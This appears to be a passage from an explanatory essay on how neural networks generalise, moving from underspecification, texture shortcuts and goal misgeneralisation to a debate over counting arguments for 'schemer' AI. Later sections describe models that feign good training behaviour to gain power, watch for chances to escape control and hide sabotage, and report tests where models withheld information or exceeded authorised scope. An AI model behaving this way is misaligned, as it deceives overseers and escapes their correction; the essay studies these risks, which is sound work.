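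The proof constructs this function by numbering the models and the questions, then defining the correct answer to question k as something that none of the first k models outputs. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later question. The proof uses nothing about transformers, training or language, so it also applies to databases, calculators and every other computer program. Its definition of truth is also very artificial, since every model on the list gets all but a finite number of questions wrong.

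Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make a mistake in use. For example, if question k comes up with probability 2^(−k), a model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes a mistake about once in a million questions. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible, even though it can't eliminate hallucination on all possible questions.

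In the same year, Kalai and colleagues objected that a model can decline to answer. A system that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, that reply is a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer. Xu and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that no program can answer every question correctly, which is a much weaker claim than that every language model must make things up.

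## What good test results do and do not warrant

People can seldom predict how a particular trained model will behave from theorems about what a network can represent, so they mostly judge models by their error on held-out examples. With enough examples, the test error is very likely to be close to the true error, whatever function the network has learned. But this guarantee covers only the average error on new examples from the same source.

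Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 10,000 test photographs wrong, an error of 1%. Ten of the 10,000 were taken at night, and the classifier gets all ten wrong. Someone then connects it to a camera that takes 30% of its photographs at night. The classifier gets all the night photographs wrong and about 0.9% of the rest, so its error rises to about 31%, even though the classifier has not changed and its test score was accurate.

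The test error limits such losses if the mix of cases changes only moderately. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common, the error can grow at most k-fold, so a fivefold change would raise this classifier's error to at most 5%. Night photographs became 300 times as common, which gives a limit of 300%, but an error rate can never exceed 100% anyway. The test error also gives no guarantee about cases that never occur in the original source.

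### Equal scores, different functions

Because many functions fit the same data, two models with the same test error may behave differently on inputs unlike the test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. To see whether this matters, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting models on stress tests, which are data sets designed to check a particular behaviour.

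In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. They tested the copies on altered ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
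| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

(The alterations are at the highest of the benchmark's levels.)

On pixelated images, networks two standard deviations above and below the average would score about 25% and 15%, although their ordinary test scores are nearly the same. The ordinary score also did not reliably predict which networks would do best on altered images. However, the average across all 50 networks fell by 56 points on pixelated images, far more than the networks differed from one another, so the seed explains only a small part of the drop.

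Chance had a larger effect on the language model BERT. D'Amour and colleagues trained five versions from different random seeds, then made 20 models from each by training it further to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The team then checked whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across professions, the correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. How much a model relied on gender therefore depended heavily on the seed, and the ordinary test did not reveal these differences.

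D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from those in which a misleading feature improves predictions on data from the training source. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and one network that diagnosed skin cancer relied strongly on the marks. Retraining such a network with another seed would probably not stop it from relying on the ink, because using the ink improves its test score.

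### Shortcuts

Networks can also share a fault even when the data would allow a better solution. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) reports tests on images in which shape and texture indicated different objects. Given a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three choices was a cat. People mostly judged by shape. In ordinary photographs shape and texture usually agree, so a network that relies on texture can still get a good test score.

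The same network learned to use shape when trained on versions of ImageNet photographs with altered textures, so the architecture did not force it to rely on texture. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) later argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning likewise come from shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual test data but fail when conditions change. They note similar problems in animal psychology and education, so shortcuts may not be unique to neural networks.

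Recent research has made the texture result less certain. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) gives the usual figure for a ResNet-50, which chooses texture over shape in 70–80% of trials, but finds a flaw in the test. Removing texture from the background of the test images raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as retraining on altered textures did. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion and cites evidence that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), however, standard image networks still relied mainly on texture when it conflicted with shape, and adding information from language during training made them rely more on shape. Many networks do seem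 to prefer texture, but how strongly depends on the test and the training.

### The coin experiment

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. A shortcut here can change what the agent's behaviour tends to achieve. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

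When the team moved the coin, the agent often still avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong outcome. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so it probably collected most coins because they were in its way. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent was weakly attracted to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

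The agents were small, and the researchers created the ambiguity on purpose. The experiments show that a high reward in training does not always show which outcome an agent will pursue elsewhere, but they do not measure how often current AI systems go wrong this way.

### Orbits without Newton

A model's correct predictions may come from a general law or from rules that work only for one task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which was true of a transformer with 109 million weights. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

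According to Newton, the gravitational force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The team trained the model further (fine-tuning) to output this force. They reasoned that a model with an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

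They then fine-tuned the model on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. On five different samples, the search gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The task was feasible, because the same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses.

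The team found a similar pattern in models trained on the board game Othello. A model's top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time. Yet when the team fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. But the models had learned more than which moves were legal. A transformer trained on Othello games could then learn to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't been trained on the games.

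In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. But Vafa and colleagues did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the result is weak evidence of how well these models could apply Newton's law when asked to.

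#### Two criticisms

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token with random starting values, so the model started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. It learned only a rough map of space, too inaccurate for calculating distances reliably.

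Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to keep errors from building up. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values. In a model that received the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In a model that received only the last two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). So the first model had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second something closer to Newton's.

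The ellipse model predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by test error would have meant choosing the model without Newton's law. The experiment was also easier than the original because every star had the same mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, and a model cannot infer an unknown mass from two positions alone.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to using fine-tuning to measure a network, because it changes the network. They trained a similar orbit model and froze its weights. A linear probe then predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on solar systems outside the training range, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole model, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. It raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.21 to 0.71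 for a network that predicted supernova simulations badly.

This is good evidence that the orbit model contained information about forces, but the probe was still off by about a quarter on average, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted included an unexplained term besides 1/r². They attribute the poor original result partly to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That can hardly explain all of it, since Vafa and colleagues used stars of many masses when they searched for formulas. Both findings may well be right. The model contained useful information about forces, but fine-tuning did not use it well, which matters to anyone who plans to adapt such a model to a new task.

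### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute almost exactly the same function. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and gives its colour, so all its outputs together form one picture, in this case a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and a program produced variations of the networks behind them. The team converted this network into ordinary layers, then used SGD to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first one's picture.

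Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so one can view it as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD network, the symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any one weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's kind of organisation fractured and entangled, because it stores one regularity in several pieces and mixes features that should be independent. To check whether they had merely looked at the wrong combinations of units, they tried other combinations and random changes to the weights, and found the same contrast.

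The two networks give the same colour for every pixel, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart, and the difference between them has no effect unless someone changes the weights. It could matter for further training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that well-organised networks lose less of what they have learned when they learn something new.

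Kumar and colleagues argue by analogy from a picture of a skull to large models. They support the analogy with examples such as GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They accept that such signs fade in larger models but think the internal problem may remain. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour alone.

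Later experiments suggest that SGD is not the whole cause. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human users. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network had fairly smooth effects, but the network's features were not neatly separated. The paper also points out that the original comparison varied two things at once, because Picbreeder changes a network's architecture as well as its weights, while SGD works with a fixed architecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent produces well-organised networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections.

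### When independently trained models agree

Many functions fit the training data, but inductive bias makes some of them far more likely than others, which gives us some reason for confidence about how a model will behave on new kinds of input. Mingard and colleagues' training runs on handwritten digits, for example, mostly ended at the same few tens of functions. A bias that suits a task well enough to give good predictions on familiar data may also give good predictions on slightly different data, and agreement among separately trained models is some evidence that it does.

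The opposing argument is that models with the same bias will also make the same mistakes. In the shape and texture tests, for example, training more networks on the same photographs would mostly have produced more networks that relied on texture.

D'Amour and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of both arguments. Two of their ResNet-50 networks typically gave the same answer on 84.0% of ImageNet photographs. At most one of the two could be right on each of the other photographs. Since their average accuracy was 75.9%, both must have been right on at least 67.9% of all the photographs. At least about 81% of their shared answers were therefore correct, which is better than either network alone.

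On ObjectNet the networks agreed on only 49.1% of the images. Each was right on about 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%, which is nearly half of the images they agreed on. If their mistakes had been unrelated and spread evenly over the classes, they would have given the same wrong answer on less than 1% of the images, although mistakes are probably less evenly spread than that because some photographs resemble a particular wrong class. Agreement was therefore good evidence of accuracy on familiar data but poor evidence on unfamiliar data, where people would most like to rely on it.

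Disagreement between models is easier to interpret, and measuring it does not require correct labels. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so disagreement on 50.9% of ObjectNet images implies an average error of at least 25%. The actual error was much higher, at 74%.

### Narrowing the possibilities

More test data from the original source does little to separate functions that all do well on it. Stress tests can separate them with much less data when we know what to look for. In the camera example, if the classifier made no mistakes on 300 night photographs, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such photographs. A random test set would need about 300,000 photographs to include 300 taken at night. Besides altering the data, we can compare subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, or change one detail of an input to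 see whether the answer changes. But a stress test can only find the kind of failure it covers. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, results on one kind of altered image did not reliably predict results on another.

Varying the conditions in the training data can change which function the model learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training on the altered textures had a similar effect on image networks. This works only for the factors that vary. If every coin in training is gold, the training data don't determine what the agent will do with a silver one.

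Inspecting a network's internals can reveal differences that do not show up in its outputs. But a successful probe shows only that the network contains some information, and the network may not use it. Vafa and colleagues add that probes may be able to read several competing descriptions from the same network. Researchers also have to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues could probe for forces and ellipses because physicists had already described both. Kumar and colleagues instead changed a weight and watched the output, which gives more direct evidence of what the weight does. However, they could see their network's entire behaviour in one picture, which is impossible for a language model.

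Built-in constraints exclude some functions altogether. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. This is reassuring for physics, where the laws were already known, but in most fields nobody knows which constraints are correct. A constraint also guarantees only the property it imposes, and a wrong one can exclude the right answer. For example, convolution can do this when the answer depends on where an object is in the image.

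## Can counting possible models predict what training produces?

Many different models can do equally well in training and still behave differently afterwards. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI think training will probably produce a model that behaves well in training only because this will help it gain power later. They argue that far more possible models fit this description than share the goals their developers intended.

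### The argument for schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a system that understands it is in training and has a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards it. A schemer tries to get a high reward now so that it, or other AI systems, will have power later.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well: gold coins in the current episode, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because the best plan for any of these goals may be to collect coins until it can act freely. So more possible schemers than non-schemers get a high reward and, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

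Carlsmith doesn't accept the counting argument as it stands, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each model. Someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal", and that he may find it convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

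His own estimate is about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and has been through current kinds of training on long, real-world tasks. The estimate also reflects doubts about whether scheming would work. For example, training might keep changing a schemer's goal even while it plays along, which would defeat one purpose of playing along.

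Hubinger (2022) makes an earlier, more confident version of the counting argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, comparing three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training to three people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Pascal because he expects punishment if he doesn't. Hubinger argues that there is essentially one model like Christ, several like Luther, because there are several equivalent ways to refer to the same text, and a huge number like Pascal, because they can care about anything.

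Hubinger then restates the count in terms of simplicity. He pictures a model as a description of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. All three kinds of model need about the same description and procedure, so they differ mainly in their goals. A schemer's goal can be very short however complicated the task is, while the other two kinds need longer goals for more complicated tasks. He concludes that gradient descent will produce deceptive models by default.

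### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs. More functions overfit than generalise, so we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen problem right, and roughly a one in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting more than half of them right. Yet trained networks do generalise to unseen problems. Belrose and Pope conclude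 that we cannot infer that one kind of model is more likely just because there are more possible models of that kind. They say the hazy argument fails for the same reason, since there are also lots of ways to overfit. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% is not directly comparable, because it assumes a model that already has goals and understands its situation.

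Gyges makes a similar comparison with creationism in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, observe that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one. But evolution doesn't draw proteins at random, because natural selection keeps those that work.

Both comparisons show that counting the possible outcomes proves nothing by itself about a process that selects among them. They are less effective against the conclusion about schemers. Natural selection removes proteins that don't work, and training removes functions that give wrong answers, but a schemer gives the right answers throughout training. It would also do well on held-out examples from the same source, where a network that overfits would fail. The success of deep learning on test data therefore refutes the parody's conclusion but is only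 weak evidence against scheming.

### The principle of indifference

The strict argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome gets the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. This works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. If we instead treated every orientation as equally likely, we would expect dice to come to rest tilted on an edge or corner, which almost never happens. And if we divided the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event would have a probability of 50%.

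*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle and choose a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the opposite third of the circle.
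- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2, because the point must lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint must lie in a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats all possibilities as equally likely, but the methods count different possibilities, so the question has no answer until we know how someone chooses the chord. Similarly, counting goals, functions or weight settings can give different probabilities of a schemer, and we can only determine which count to use from the training process.

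One commenter objected that the choice of measure hardly matters, because goals compatible with human survival get a tiny share under almost any measure that doesn't specifically favour them. The post's author replied that this is also a counting argument, but about measures instead of goals. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, the author added, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet it wasn't hard for evolution to produce intelligent animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to find a training process that selects for harmless AI in the same way. The author still grants that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems.

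### Counting programs or weight settings

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others objected that the count should be over programs or weight settings, many of which compute the same function, rather than over functions. If programs are drawn at random, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' example, a function that needs only K bits has a probability of about 2^(−K). A program for addition is short, while a table of arbitrary answers to all 100 million problems takes about 1.4 billion bits. This count therefore predicts that a network will learn to add, so the parody doesn't apply to it. The parameter-function map of small networks also favours simple functions.

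The weighted count may still favour schemers. The researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A program that takes whatever is in memory as its goal is shorter than one that spells out the intended goal. If a capable model with almost any goal would behave as intended during training, the shorter program fits the training data just as well.

Whether schemers outweigh models with the intended goal depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify and one in a thousand random goals would lead to scheming, schemers have about a billion times as much weight as models with the intended goal. But if the reasoning needed for scheming adds 30 bits to the program, the two have about equal weight, and if it adds 50 bits, models with the intended goal have about a million times as much weight as schemers.

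Belrose replied that nobody had shown that such reasoning about programs applies to neural networks. Belrose thought the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks would be a better measure, but had not seen anyone use it to make the counting argument. Hubinger agreed that this would be a good kind of measure, but said that it is hard to connect to a property such as deception. The claim that more weight settings produce schemers than non-schemers is therefore a conjecture, and it could easily be false.

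Defenders of the counting argument can also point out that engineers spent decades reducing overfitting. They tried many architectures and training methods and kept those with low test error, so a typical learning method might do much worse. This is partly true, but even the worst of Das and colleagues' networks did far better than guessing, so generalisation doesn't require a perfect method. More importantly, engineers could improve their methods because test error revealed overfitting. A schemer would get a good test score, so the same kind of search would not lead engineers to methods that avoid schemers.

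### How much simpler a schemer's goal would be

Carlsmith thinks that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage is tiny. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, of which at most 1% represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward to behave well in training. It saves only on whatever directs its behaviour towards one concept instead of another. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them, which at one weight per bit would take 50 of the trillion weights.

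How much these 50 bits matter depends on how training favours simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing weights for other uses, saving 50 weights is negligible. But if the probability of each model falls as 2^(−K), a 50-bit difference makes the simpler model about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Hubinger's argument needs something like this second kind of preference, while Carlsmith doesn't assume it. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this exponential pattern in random networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, but nobody knows whether it applies to the goals of a large language model.

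A preference that strong would also have strange consequences. If the simplest long-term goal were producing as much hydrogen as possible, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. If concepts prominent in training were instead easier to turn into goals, that would also favour the intended goal and the reward.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In the parody, simplicity should favour overfitting, because a network that gives the same answer to every unseen problem is simpler outside the training set than one that adds correctly. This parody is weaker than their first, because a full description of the overfitting network must include the 992 training answers. Listing them takes about 14,000 bits, and a program for addition can be much shorter.

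### The cost of deception

Hubinger and Carlsmith agree that schemers have to do extra computation. A schemer must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape control or is facing a test. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must also hide the evidence.

Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation that scheming needs with the weights that a simpler goal saves. If a network performs 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and uses ten of them to decide to play along, the decision takes up 0.1% of its computation. That share is a thousand times as large as the millionth of its weights that the simpler goal saves. He therefore thinks the extra computation outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though both may be too small to affect training. Scheming would also need less extra computation if the model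 could do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion.

Even a small disadvantage in training could outweigh a very lopsided count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the range of goals. Then 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But gradient descent can't separate a schemer from an honest model, however many steps it takes, if both give the same outputs and are equally easy for training to reach.

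Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on a preference for fast computation, because larger models, which compute more, generalise better. He cites double descent, where the smallest network that fits the training data has the worst test loss. This evidence is weak because a smaller network has fewer weights to describe as well as less to compute, so the result counts against that kind of simplicity as much as against speed. Cheng and Spiegel also found no pronounced peak in test loss when they averaged over many networks.

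Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, and that much of a deep network behaves like a collection of shallower ones. Both tendencies would make a schemer less likely, because it needs long chains of reasoning and has to change its behaviour suddenly when it notices a subtle cue that it can escape. This is a reasonable argument about small networks, but language models can already change their answers when one word changes, and they can carry out long chains of reasoning by writing down intermediate steps. Byrnes points out that the complexity of long-term planning makes it less likely that a model can scheme at all. Training has already overcome that obstacle in a model that can plan and deceive.

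### Whether there is a goal or an algorithm to count

Counting goals makes most sense if a network stores its goal in a separate part, so that replacing the goal would redirect all the network's abilities. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a part, because the network would have to keep information and skills that are useless for its current goal but might help with another, and it usually does better by specialising. In their view, a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and its "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

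They doubt that even an explicit internal goal would lead to scheming. A hospital system might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier considers least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

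Hubinger and Belrose have a similar dispute about algorithms. Hubinger wants to count the algorithms that networks carry out rather than the functions they compute. Belrose doubts that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network carries out, beyond its weights and its function. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks computed almost the same function but were organised differently. This suggests an intermediate position, in which there are facts about a network's workings that its function leaves out, but these facts don't single out one program whose length we could measure.

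The question of scheming doesn't depend on settling this. Belrose and Pope accept that two models with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation, so we can ask directly what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape control. The answer depends on how the model generalises to situations that training may not have covered, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks with nearly the same test score can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Belrose and Pope consider it an open question which learned patterns become more influential in such situations. Their 0.1% estimate for scheming therefore seems too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming is rare.

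### What a count can contribute

A count of possible models can predict the result of training if it uses a measure that matches training. In the sampling experiments on handwritten digits, researchers could say exactly which functions they were counting, estimate how likely random weights were to produce each one, and compare these estimates with the results of a million training runs. Researchers cannot yet do this for schemers, because they cannot tell from a model's weights whether it is a schemer, sample typical weights for a large language model, or check a prediction against trained models whose motives are known.

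Researchers studying inductive bias have found preferences for simple functions, small norms and low sensitivity, mostly in small networks or image classifiers. These preferences help explain why a network learns to add instead of memorising answers. But we can't infer from them whether it is simpler for a language model to have the goals its developers intended, or to have other goals and pretend to share the intended ones. Hubinger himself said it was unclear whether developers would need to supply ten bits of extra selection against deception or 10,000.

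The strict argument fails because nothing supports its assumption that all the counted models are equally likely. The hazy argument is a good reason not to treat high reward in training as proof that a model has the intended goal, but it cannot justify any particular probability, such as 25%.

### Evidence from observed behaviour

Another kind of evidence comes from testing models that training has produced. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that several leading models sometimes acted covertly in tests, for example by withholding relevant information. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

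We can learn from such results without deciding how to count possible models, because one clear case is enough to show that training can produce a behaviour. But covert or unauthorised actions are not necessarily scheming in Carlsmith's sense, since a model may take them to finish its current task rather than to gain power later. Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret if the model can recognise a test. Hubinger expects that further training of a model caught deceiving would often just make it more careful about when to act.

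Training many models under varied conditions would be more informative than testing a single model. Researchers could record how often each kind of training led to covert behaviour, and so measure these frequencies directly instead of trying to infer them from counting arguments.
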